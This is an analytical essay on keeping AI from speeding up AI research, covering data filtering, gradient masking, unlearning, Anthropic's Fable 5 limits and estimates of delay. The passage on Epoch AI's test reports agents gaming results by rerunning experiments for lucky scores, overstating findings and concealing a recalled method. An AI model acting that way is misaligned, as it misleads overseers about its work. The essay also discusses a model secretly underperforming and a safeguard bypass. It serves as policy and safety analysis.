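The most direct method is to remove the unwanted documents before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon, using harmless questions about related science to measure what the models knew. Their filter worked in stages:

1. A language model read about 24,000 documents on the subject and listed their key terms.
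2. A simple program searched the training documents for those terms. About 92% contained too few of them to need further checking.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to concern the unwanted subject. The team discarded those that scored above a threshold.

The filter used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, removing 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training.

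The team then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on questions about the targeted biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, but still worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

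The effect was also hard to reverse. The team tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

However, the filter did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a separate safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. But none of the safeguards worked against someone who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

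These were small models by current standards, and the team had not trained them to follow instructions. There is some evidence that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes, and for the largest, filtering multiplied the compute needed to learn medicine by 7,000.

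Developers can also train a model to be worse at the unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and regularly interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a billion-parameter model trained this way had to be fine-tuned on over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

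### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filters make mistakes, because a document about something else can contain a few paragraphs on the unwanted subject. Developers can instead confine what the model learns about the subject to a part of the network that they can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

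Before training, the developers set aside a small share of the parameters for the unwanted subject. They then treat the training text in three ways:

- **Text they have identified as being about the subject** changes only the reserved parameters.
- **Text they are confident is about something else** passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
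- **All other text** trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

When training ends, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method can work even when developers fail to identify some of the text it targets. In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the parameters reserved for Spanish. They had left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, but the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed them rather than the rest of the network. Leakage into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

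They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Masking removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Masking needed about 5 to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge. The table shows how much biology text the model needed in fine-tuning to match a model that had never had biology removed.

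| How the developers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking was therefore as hard to reverse as the stricter filter, but kept more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and the models were far too small to test for dangerous abilities. The researchers expect masking, like filtering, to fail when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

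A single training run also produces two versions of the model, one with the reserved parameters and one without. Shilov and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a company could give the full version to trusted medical researchers. If the removed subject were machine learning, the full version could help the company with its own research, and somebody would have to make sure the company did not use it.

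### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it is much cheaper than training a new one. Developers collect examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then train it to reduce

forgetting loss + *w* × retention loss

The forgetting loss is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the retention loss rises if its other abilities get worse. Developers set the weight *w* according to how much they care about protecting those abilities.

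Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. In the Wikipedia experiment, fine-tuning restored biology to the unlearned model about seven times as fast as to the masked one. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text can undo this kind of safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the biology.

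### From biology to machine learning

No published experiment appears to have removed knowledge of machine learning as a whole from a model and then tested how well it could do AI research. Experiments so far have removed knowledge of biology, medicine, a language or individual algorithms. Whether their results carry over to AI research depends partly on what kind of ability it is.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. AI research involves some precise knowledge, including how particular training methods work and which settings suit them. But a researcher also needs to program, do mathematics, find faults and design fair comparisons, and a model can learn these skills from textbooks, software projects and papers in every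 science. Claude found the cause of the crashes in Anthropic's training jobs mainly by testing one setting at a time. Removing machine-learning papers would probably leave a model able to do this.

Removing the general skills as well would make the model much less useful for everything else. Deciding where machine learning ends would also be difficult. Statistics courses teach many of the same methods, and much of the code that trains neural networks is public. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A classifier for machine learning might do worse, because machine learning overlaps with so much ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether filtering one subject damages abilities in others and whether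 an unwanted ability can emerge from text that passed the filter.

The closest experiment is in computer science. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and tested whether they could reinvent each one. To remove an algorithm, the team asked the model questions about it and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model a programming problem whose time limit was meant to require an algorithm as efficient as the missing one. The model could run its code, get feedback on what went wrong, and try again. In some attempts, the team also gave it an outline of the approach or step-by-step instructions.

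| Algorithms solved at least once, out of 20 | No hint | Outline | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with extended reasoning | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B, without it | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 12B, with extended reasoning | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Without hints, every model failed to reinvent the same 9 of the 20 algorithms. The models often recovered simple methods, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, but none recovered Strassen's faster way of multiplying matrices. Human experts had to invent all of these algorithms, but before unlearning, the two reasoning models could solve nearly every problem because they had learned them. Even stopping a model from writing an algorithm's name, without changing the model's parameters, reduced its success rate by about a quarter on average. The models apparently relied heavily on remembering algorithms,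 so removing knowledge can make a real difference.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* recovered much of what they had lost when the relevant biology was included in their prompts. Published AI research is free online, so a model trained without it could likewise read the papers when it started work. *Deep Ignorance* notes that a model with a search tool probably adds little to the danger in biology, because a person could search for the same facts. This reasoning does not apply to AI research, where the company already has the papers and wants more labour to put them to use.

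Zhao and colleagues' results don't show what a much larger model could reinvent. Their models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and some of the supposedly missing knowledge may have survived the unlearning. Removing a single algorithm lowered their larger model's score on a mathematics competition from 82% to 68% on average, and removing one that reverses a step in text compression lowered it to 46%. Unlearning a whole field could therefore seriously damage a model's other abilities, although filtering might do less harm.

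The experiments in biology test whether an outsider with a copy of the model can restore knowledge its developers removed. With knowledge of AI research, the developers themselves would have the strongest reason to restore it, as well as the best data and the most chips. The longest fine-tuning attempts in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 17 hours on two chips. Restoring a whole field to a leading model would take far more, but a company that trains such models could afford it. Filtering is therefore more promising for models that a company sells or releases than for those it uses in its own research. Even then, customers could give the model the missing papers. Anthropic's 2026 limits on Claude's help with model development instead applied when people used the model.

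Withholding research knowledge during training may still limit a model that can read the papers later. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subject may be less effective than including the subject from the start of its training. Reading a few papers in a prompt may be even less effective than fine-tuning as a substitute for learning from the whole literature. A model without that background might implement a method it had just read about but fail to see which of a hundred methods suits a new problem. Nobody has measured how large this disadvantage would be in machine learning.

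### A training method the models had not seen

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the nearest thing to a direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method to match a recent human discovery. The agents had no internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time to come up with ideas, write the code and run experiments.

The human discovery came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model trained on code or mathematics usually receives one score per attempt, which gives little indication of what went wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message that explains the failure. The paper's method, SDPO, turns these messages into much more detailed guidance without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

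The paper was too recent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have seen it in training. Measured generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI credited it with 15%, and most of the improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

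Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and could recall details of it. They did better, although neither matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye think memory accounts for most of its score. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but stopped after several experiments went badly.

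The newer models were also stronger in general, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from knowing about SDPO. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 162 for Sol and 164 for Fable 5.1. Based on past trends reported by Cunningham and colleagues, a four-point gain is nearly what developers would get from doubling the efficiency of their algorithms. A stronger model might have done better at this task without having seen the paper. The search for SDPO in the code is good evidence that Astra used what it knew, but it does not measure how much that knowledge helped.

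Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, which avoids the difference in general ability, but the model still did not match the original score. Knowing the method was therefore not enough to carry it out well, which fits the distinction between knowledge and research skill.

A larger limitation of the test, for the question of withholding, is that Sol and Fable 5 had missed one paper but had learned from the rest of the machine-learning literature. Their results show how hard it was for them to add the next discovery to a field they knew well. A model that had never learned about the field would probably have done worse, at least without access to the papers. The test does not measure how much worse, or how much of the difference the model could make up by reading them.

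Selective gradient masking would allow a cleaner experiment. Developers could confine a model's knowledge of machine learning to removable parameters, test the model on the same research problems with and without those parameters, then repeat the comparison with the relevant papers in the prompt. If the papers closed most of the gap, keeping them out of training would do little to limit a model that could search the web. If a large gap remained, what a model learns in training would be hard to replace by reading, and withholding it could slow research even if every paper were public.

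## Anthropic's 2026 limits on Claude's help with model development

Anthropic limited how customers could use its models' knowledge of machine learning, but did not remove that knowledge. On 9 June 2026 the company released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. On page 13 of the system card, the document that reports the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that it would make Fable less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and that it would not tell those users when it did so. Its examples of such work were pretraining pipelines, systems for training on many chips at once, and the design of machine learning chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by an AI researcher, points out that the launch announcement mentioned none of this.

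Fable already had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude by training on its answers. When one of those filters flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Fable would still answer flagged requests about model development, but Anthropic planned to weaken those answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

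Given those figures, the limits could still have a large effect on the few organisations concerned. If these organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their traffic. If they used it ten times as much, which is plausible for AI developers, the share would be about 3%.

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers whose models posed similar dangers to its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but an automatic limit would also apply to customers who were willing to ignore those terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was thinking especially of rivals in China.

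### The reversal

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the hidden limits "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolies.

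On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible limit, so making one robust enough takes time. It said it could target a hidden limit more narrowly, and so release Fable quickly while affecting few people by mistake.

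From that week, Fable visibly handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. The restriction itself stayed, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out. It also remained in place after a separate interruption, when the US government imposed export controls because of a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter against that technique.

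### The policy for Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. But the limits on model development still apply, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the reversal | Fable 5.2 |
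|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of limited work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems, chip design | The same | Distributed training systems, chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
| What the user of a Claude app gets | A weakened answer from Fable | An answer from Opus 4.8 | An answer from Opus 5 |
| Does the user know? | No | Yes | Yes |

Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger it even if the user's question would not. Customers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic charges for these refusals and says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

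The company has since extended the limits to Claude Opus 5.5, whose flagged requests also go to Opus 5. Opus 5 itself has no such limit, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The policy therefore withholds only the newest models' advantage over Opus 5. The replacement model has also improved since June, because Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 across the board.

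### Safety and competition

A company that sells a model able to speed up AI research also speeds up the work of customers whose safety measures it cannot inspect. But it can see their requests and filter them without waiting for a law or a treaty, and almost all its customers lose nothing when it does. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse to help speed up AI research, even if those reasons were partly commercial, and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusal.

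Anthropic's safety and commercial motives for the limits are hard to separate. The revised *System Card* (2026) still presents the limits mainly as a response to the risks of faster AI development. Anthropic's documentation for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the same filter as covering work on competing models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. The filter is also an imperfect match for the stated safety concern. It checks the request and not the sender's safeguards, so a rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's would get the same refusal as a careless one.

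### The cost to safety research

The filter may also catch safety research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives as examples studying a model's internal workings and changing its training to make it safer. The researcher who wrote the post asked friends in the field whether the hidden limits would affect their projects. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use Fable at all.

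Anthropic's best reply is that the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and that anyone it catches wrongly can still get an answer from a capable model. One commenter on the post had been checking doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the filter moved the work to Opus 4.8. That looks like a false positive, but the commenter thought Opus 4.8's work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification. By September, Anthropic counted this filter among those with its lowest false-positive rates, although it gave no figure.

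The reply is weaker for research that needs the strongest model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the filters hindered independent testers who wanted to measure what Fable itself can do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, testers had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs programmes that give vetted biologists and security specialists fuller access to some of its models. A similar programme for safety researchers would answer much of the objection, but the help pages list none for model development.

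### The cost of hiding the limits

A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable under the original policy could not have known whether the problem was hard, the model had made an ordinary error or Anthropic had weakened the answer. That doubt would have extended well beyond 0.03% of traffic. User reports of mistakes had helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters, but users could not have reported mistakes they couldn't see. Outsiders would also have struggled to notice if the company widened the limits. Anthropic had arranged for its own model to appear to help while deliberately holding back, a behavior that worries safety researchers.

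Anthropic expected visible limits to produce more false positives than hidden ones, and this argument for hiding them deserves some weight. But nobody outside the company could have checked the error rate of hidden limits, and a user affected by an error could have done nothing about it. Anthropic conceded the point in its apology, telling users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place".

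### Keeping the ability for itself

Making the limits visible did not address the complaint that Anthropic was reserving a powerful research tool for itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares the policy to pulling up a ladder. If models like Mythos greatly speed up AI development, withholding them makes it harder for other companies, academics and open-source developers to catch up. A few people at one company also decided which research everyone else could do with its best public model. mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, adds that Anthropic built its models from the open internet and now forbids others to use Claude to build competitors.

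In Anthropic's defence, giving everyone a dangerous ability also has risks, and its largest rivals have strong models of their own. *4 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”* (Willison, 2026) describes an OpenAI chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. The median researcher spent almost nothing in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August. Such a company loses little if Claude will not help it. The limits therefore most affect smaller groups that have to buy access to a leading model, and those groups are the least likely to start an intelligence explosion.

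### Howard's opposite rule

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, proposed reversing the policy. He argued that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should slow its own work first. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, adding that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Willison (2026) quotes the proposal in full, including Howard's remark that he does not want to slow recursive self-improvement at all and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

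The frontier would still advance under this rule, because the leader's human researchers would keep working and could use older models or rivals' models.

Rivals, meanwhile, would have the best model and no restriction. Suppose that a leader under the ban gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and everyone else gains 29, which are roughly Anthropic's earlier and recent rates. A lead of 7 points would then last six months, during which the frontier would rise by 7.5 points instead of 14.5. After that, the ban would apply to the new leader and no longer to the old one. If the two companies kept overtaking each other, each would spend about half its time under the ban, and the frontier would rise by about 22 points a year. With three companies level at the front, it would rise by about 24. These figures probably overstate how much the rule would slow progress, because AI is not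 responsible for the whole difference between 15 and 29.

Howard's rule also depends on a public ranking, but companies often use a new model internally before they release it. The rule would also give the strongest research tool to every other developer, including careless ones, which is what Anthropic wanted to prevent. It would, however, restrict the company best placed to advance the frontier. Extending the ban to every developer near the frontier would stop them from overtaking each other in this way, and would be closer to the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic has offered to join.

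### Anthropic's own loop

None of the limits on customers applied to Anthropic's own research. When the company released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. By November, METR had estimated that the overall pace had about doubled. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic still did not consider its newest model to have crossed the threshold for automated research.

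In a presentation to investors that month, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said that bringing a new kind of chip into use had once taken dozens of engineers several months. Willison reports that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human intervention, and that Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels. Customers cannot use Fable 5.2 to write kernels for "certain non-standard chips", though Anthropic does not specify which ones. Brown also expected that Claude would eventually find, entirely by itself, ways to train models with less compute, and he presented such discoveries as a competitive advantage.

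The limits may have kept some help from developers with weaker safeguards, as Anthropic said they were meant to. But slowing those developers delays an intelligence explosion only if one of them would otherwise have started it first, or if the leader uses its safer lead to slow down. Anthropic has made any pause conditional on what its rivals do, and in the meantime it has kept its software loop running with models at least as capable as those it restricts for customers.

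## How much delay a restriction would buy

The delay from keeping AI out of AI research depends mainly on how much AI was speeding up the work and how far behind the nearest developer ignoring the restriction is. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by *s*, the same progress without AI takes *s* times as long.

### A year's progress without AI

METR's figures for Anthropic imply a research speed-up of about 1.7. Without AI, what the company now achieves in a year would therefore take 20 months, a delay of eight months. Tadepalli estimates a lower speed-up, less than about 1.3, which would make the delay less than four months. With a tenfold speed-up, the delay would be nine years.

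| Research speed-up from AI | Time that a year's progress takes without AI | Delay | What a cheat achieves in one month, in months of permitted research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 16 months | 4 months | 1.3 |
| 1.7 | 20 months | 8 months | 1.7 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 years | 9 years | 10 |

The stronger the loop, therefore, the more delay a restriction would cause, but also the more a company would gain by breaking the restriction. A company that secretly used AI for research for a month would gain about three weeks on rivals that complied if the speed-up were 1.7, and nine months if it were 10.

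These figures assume that every developer obeys the restriction, that AI contributes nothing once it begins, and that *s* stays constant. A restriction that leaves AI some role causes less delay. If a rule requiring human review cut the speed-up from 10 to 3, progress that would have taken one year would take 3.3 years, compared with 10 years if AI contributed nothing.

Ten is also a high figure for the speedup in AI progress as a whole. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. But AI also improves because developers train larger models, and a restriction on automated research would not stop that. If larger training runs accounted for half of earlier progress, making software progress ten times as fast would make overall progress 5.5 times as fast. A year of that progress would then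 take five and a half years without automated research.

The speed-up is unlikely to stay constant if the software loop accelerates. The *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, allowed for this by estimating how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI research ability to the next, then shortening that time by a speed-up that rose along the way. In the accelerating example of the growth equation, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in 31 months. A fixed number of people with the same chips would need about 37 years, even if their first doubling also took six months. More researchers and chips would shorten that time considerably, but the delay could still be far longer than an estimate based on today's speed-up.

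### The first rival outside the restriction

Most of this delay disappears if one capable developer stays outside the restriction. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of capability in January 2028, and a rival six months behind would reach it in July. If only the leader gives up automated research, the rival still gets there in July. The restriction then delays that capability by only six months, even if the leader would need ten years to get there without automated research.

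A single company has little time before competitors catch up. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead lasted only a little over three months. American companies together have more time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the same index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing body, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

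Models that anyone can download are closer still on general ability. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, but its *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. A downloaded model can help with research, but building its successor also requires chips. All these comparisons use published models, and companies may be using better ones internally, so the true gaps could be longer or shorter.

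The six-month limit assumes that the rival would advance just as fast without a leader ahead of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts this. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If a rival six months behind owes half its pace to what it learns from the leader, and the leader stops completely, the rival can still reach the leader's last position in six months by learning from work the leader has already done. After that it moves at half speed, so it needs two years to make the next year's worth of progress. The rival therefore takes 30 months to reach a point the leader would have reached in 12, a delay of 18 months instead of 6.

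Copying can also shorten a rival's lag behind the leading developer. In a practice called distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. This keeps the lag short before a restriction, but it helps less after the rival has caught up, because there is no longer a stronger model to copy. Stealing the leader's model would eliminate the lag at once.

Governments can also lengthen the gap. IFP recommends tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment, acting against distillation and protecting models better from theft, partly to give the United States more time to manage automated research. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would add up to two months to the average gap of seven.

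Chip controls might have a larger effect once AI does most of the research, because a company's chips then run its researchers as well as its experiments. In the basic model with λ at 0.5, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good software would improve that software at about a third of the leader's pace. It would not keep the same speed-up, and its six months would lengthen.

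But better algorithms gradually make up for missing chips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The rival might take longer because it would have fewer chips for experiments, or catch up sooner if AI did its research.

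Each developer that joins a restriction moves the limit to the next one outside it.

| Who complies | First rival outside | Rough limit on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Another American company | About 3 months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 7 months |
| The United States and China, with inspections | A secret project on hidden chips | From about 4 years to more than a decade |

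The longest estimated delay comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says inspectors should be able to trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the power that large data centres use. The project's forecasters calculate that a secret effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith calculates more simply that a project with 1.5% of the leader's chips would take about four years to match a paused leader, though it would then have to advance further by itself. Both estimates are several times longer than any delay the United States could gain alone.

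### Chips that accumulate in the meantime

Chip factories would keep running during a restriction on automated research, and the chips they produce would make the self-improvement loop faster when the restriction ends. In the basic model with λ at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the pace of software progress. The compute used in AI development has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, each year of restriction would double the pace of software progress once the restriction ends.

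Suppose the research needed for some dangerous capability would take a year with today's chips, and governments halt it for a year. With the better chips available after the halt, the research takes six months, so the capability arrives after 18 months, six months later than it would have without the halt. After a two-year halt, the research takes three months and the net delay is 15 months. (This ignores chips that arrive while the research is going on.) The overhang cancels part of the delay, but the capability still cannot arrive before the halt ends. The more serious effect of the overhang is that, after a two-year halt, people have three months to notice and respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year.

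Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a larger version. Under Plan A, a deal would pause software progress around 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing, to about 100 times its starting size by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the deal, and a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same process could take less than a day.

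Those multipliers correspond to a λ of about 0.7. With λ at 0.5 they would be 10 and 100, which is still alarming. But both calculations assume that no part of the research needs a fixed amount of time. If training a model or getting an experiment's result must take at least a few days, extra chips cannot fit a year's work into a day.

Algorithms would build up along with chips. Under Plan A, companies could keep inventing algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion.

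A restriction can create an overhang without any new chips. One of Kokotajlo's more modest proposals would require AI companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research. If that rule lapsed, a company could immediately move all its compute to research, though it would lose its customers' revenue. With λ at 0.5, five times the research compute would make software progress about 2.2 times as fast.

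Forethought concludes that how much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have been fatal anyway, making it faster does little additional harm. If a shortage of compute would have prevented one, the chips built up during a deal meant to delay the software loop could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

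Defenders of a restriction reply that safety research would advance too. Companies could use the additional chips to study their models and to run supervised AI systems on alignment, so they would at least understand their models better when the faster explosion began. Whether this outweighs the danger depends on how much of the safety work still applies to the models that come after the release.

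Plan A also proposes making the build-up reversible. Each side would put its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat, because the country that had been cheated would also lose its own data centres, and it would have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot-run economy to stop the other side's data centres from being rebuilt. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of compute first and letting software advance slowly, because governments could build more chips later but few would agree to scrap chips they already had. The drawback is that a secret project could copy new algorithms more easily than data centres.

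Limits on compute would also cause delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models software progress as limited by experiments rather than researchers. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the projected date at which a model completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

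The relationship held up fairly well across models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But the underlying model assumes that a software explosion cannot happen, so it cannot be used to test whether compute limits would prevent one. Limits on compute work best if experiments are the bottleneck, and limits on AI labour work best if they are not. A government that does not know which is true therefore has a reason to impose both.

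### Whether the time would be worth having

Sceptics doubt that states would stop, and expect AI to keep advancing even if they did. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is unlikely to join a pause, because the American lead rests mainly on access to compute and China is determined to close that gap. Even Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance.

Even if everyone complied with a restriction, human researchers would still have a growing supply of chips. At the recent growth rates that Davidson and colleagues estimate, effective compute would rise more than twelvefold a year. People achieved most of that recent growth with little help from AI. A perfect ban on automated research would return the industry to roughly the pace of the early 2020s, when progress was already fast.

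Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore restrict human research as well. *Why a research ban?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. It guesses that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Carlsmith agrees that better algorithms could undermine any limit on compute, but he fears the surveillance governments would need to be sure nobody was working on them in secret.

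The case for restraint in Carlsmith's essay holds even if much of the sceptics' argument is right. He thinks limits on compute could last for a few years but probably not for decades, and that a few years could be enough to matter. Making AI safe takes time at each stage, even when AI does most of the safety research. The early years of a delay are also likely to be the most useful, because researchers can make the easier safety discoveries first.

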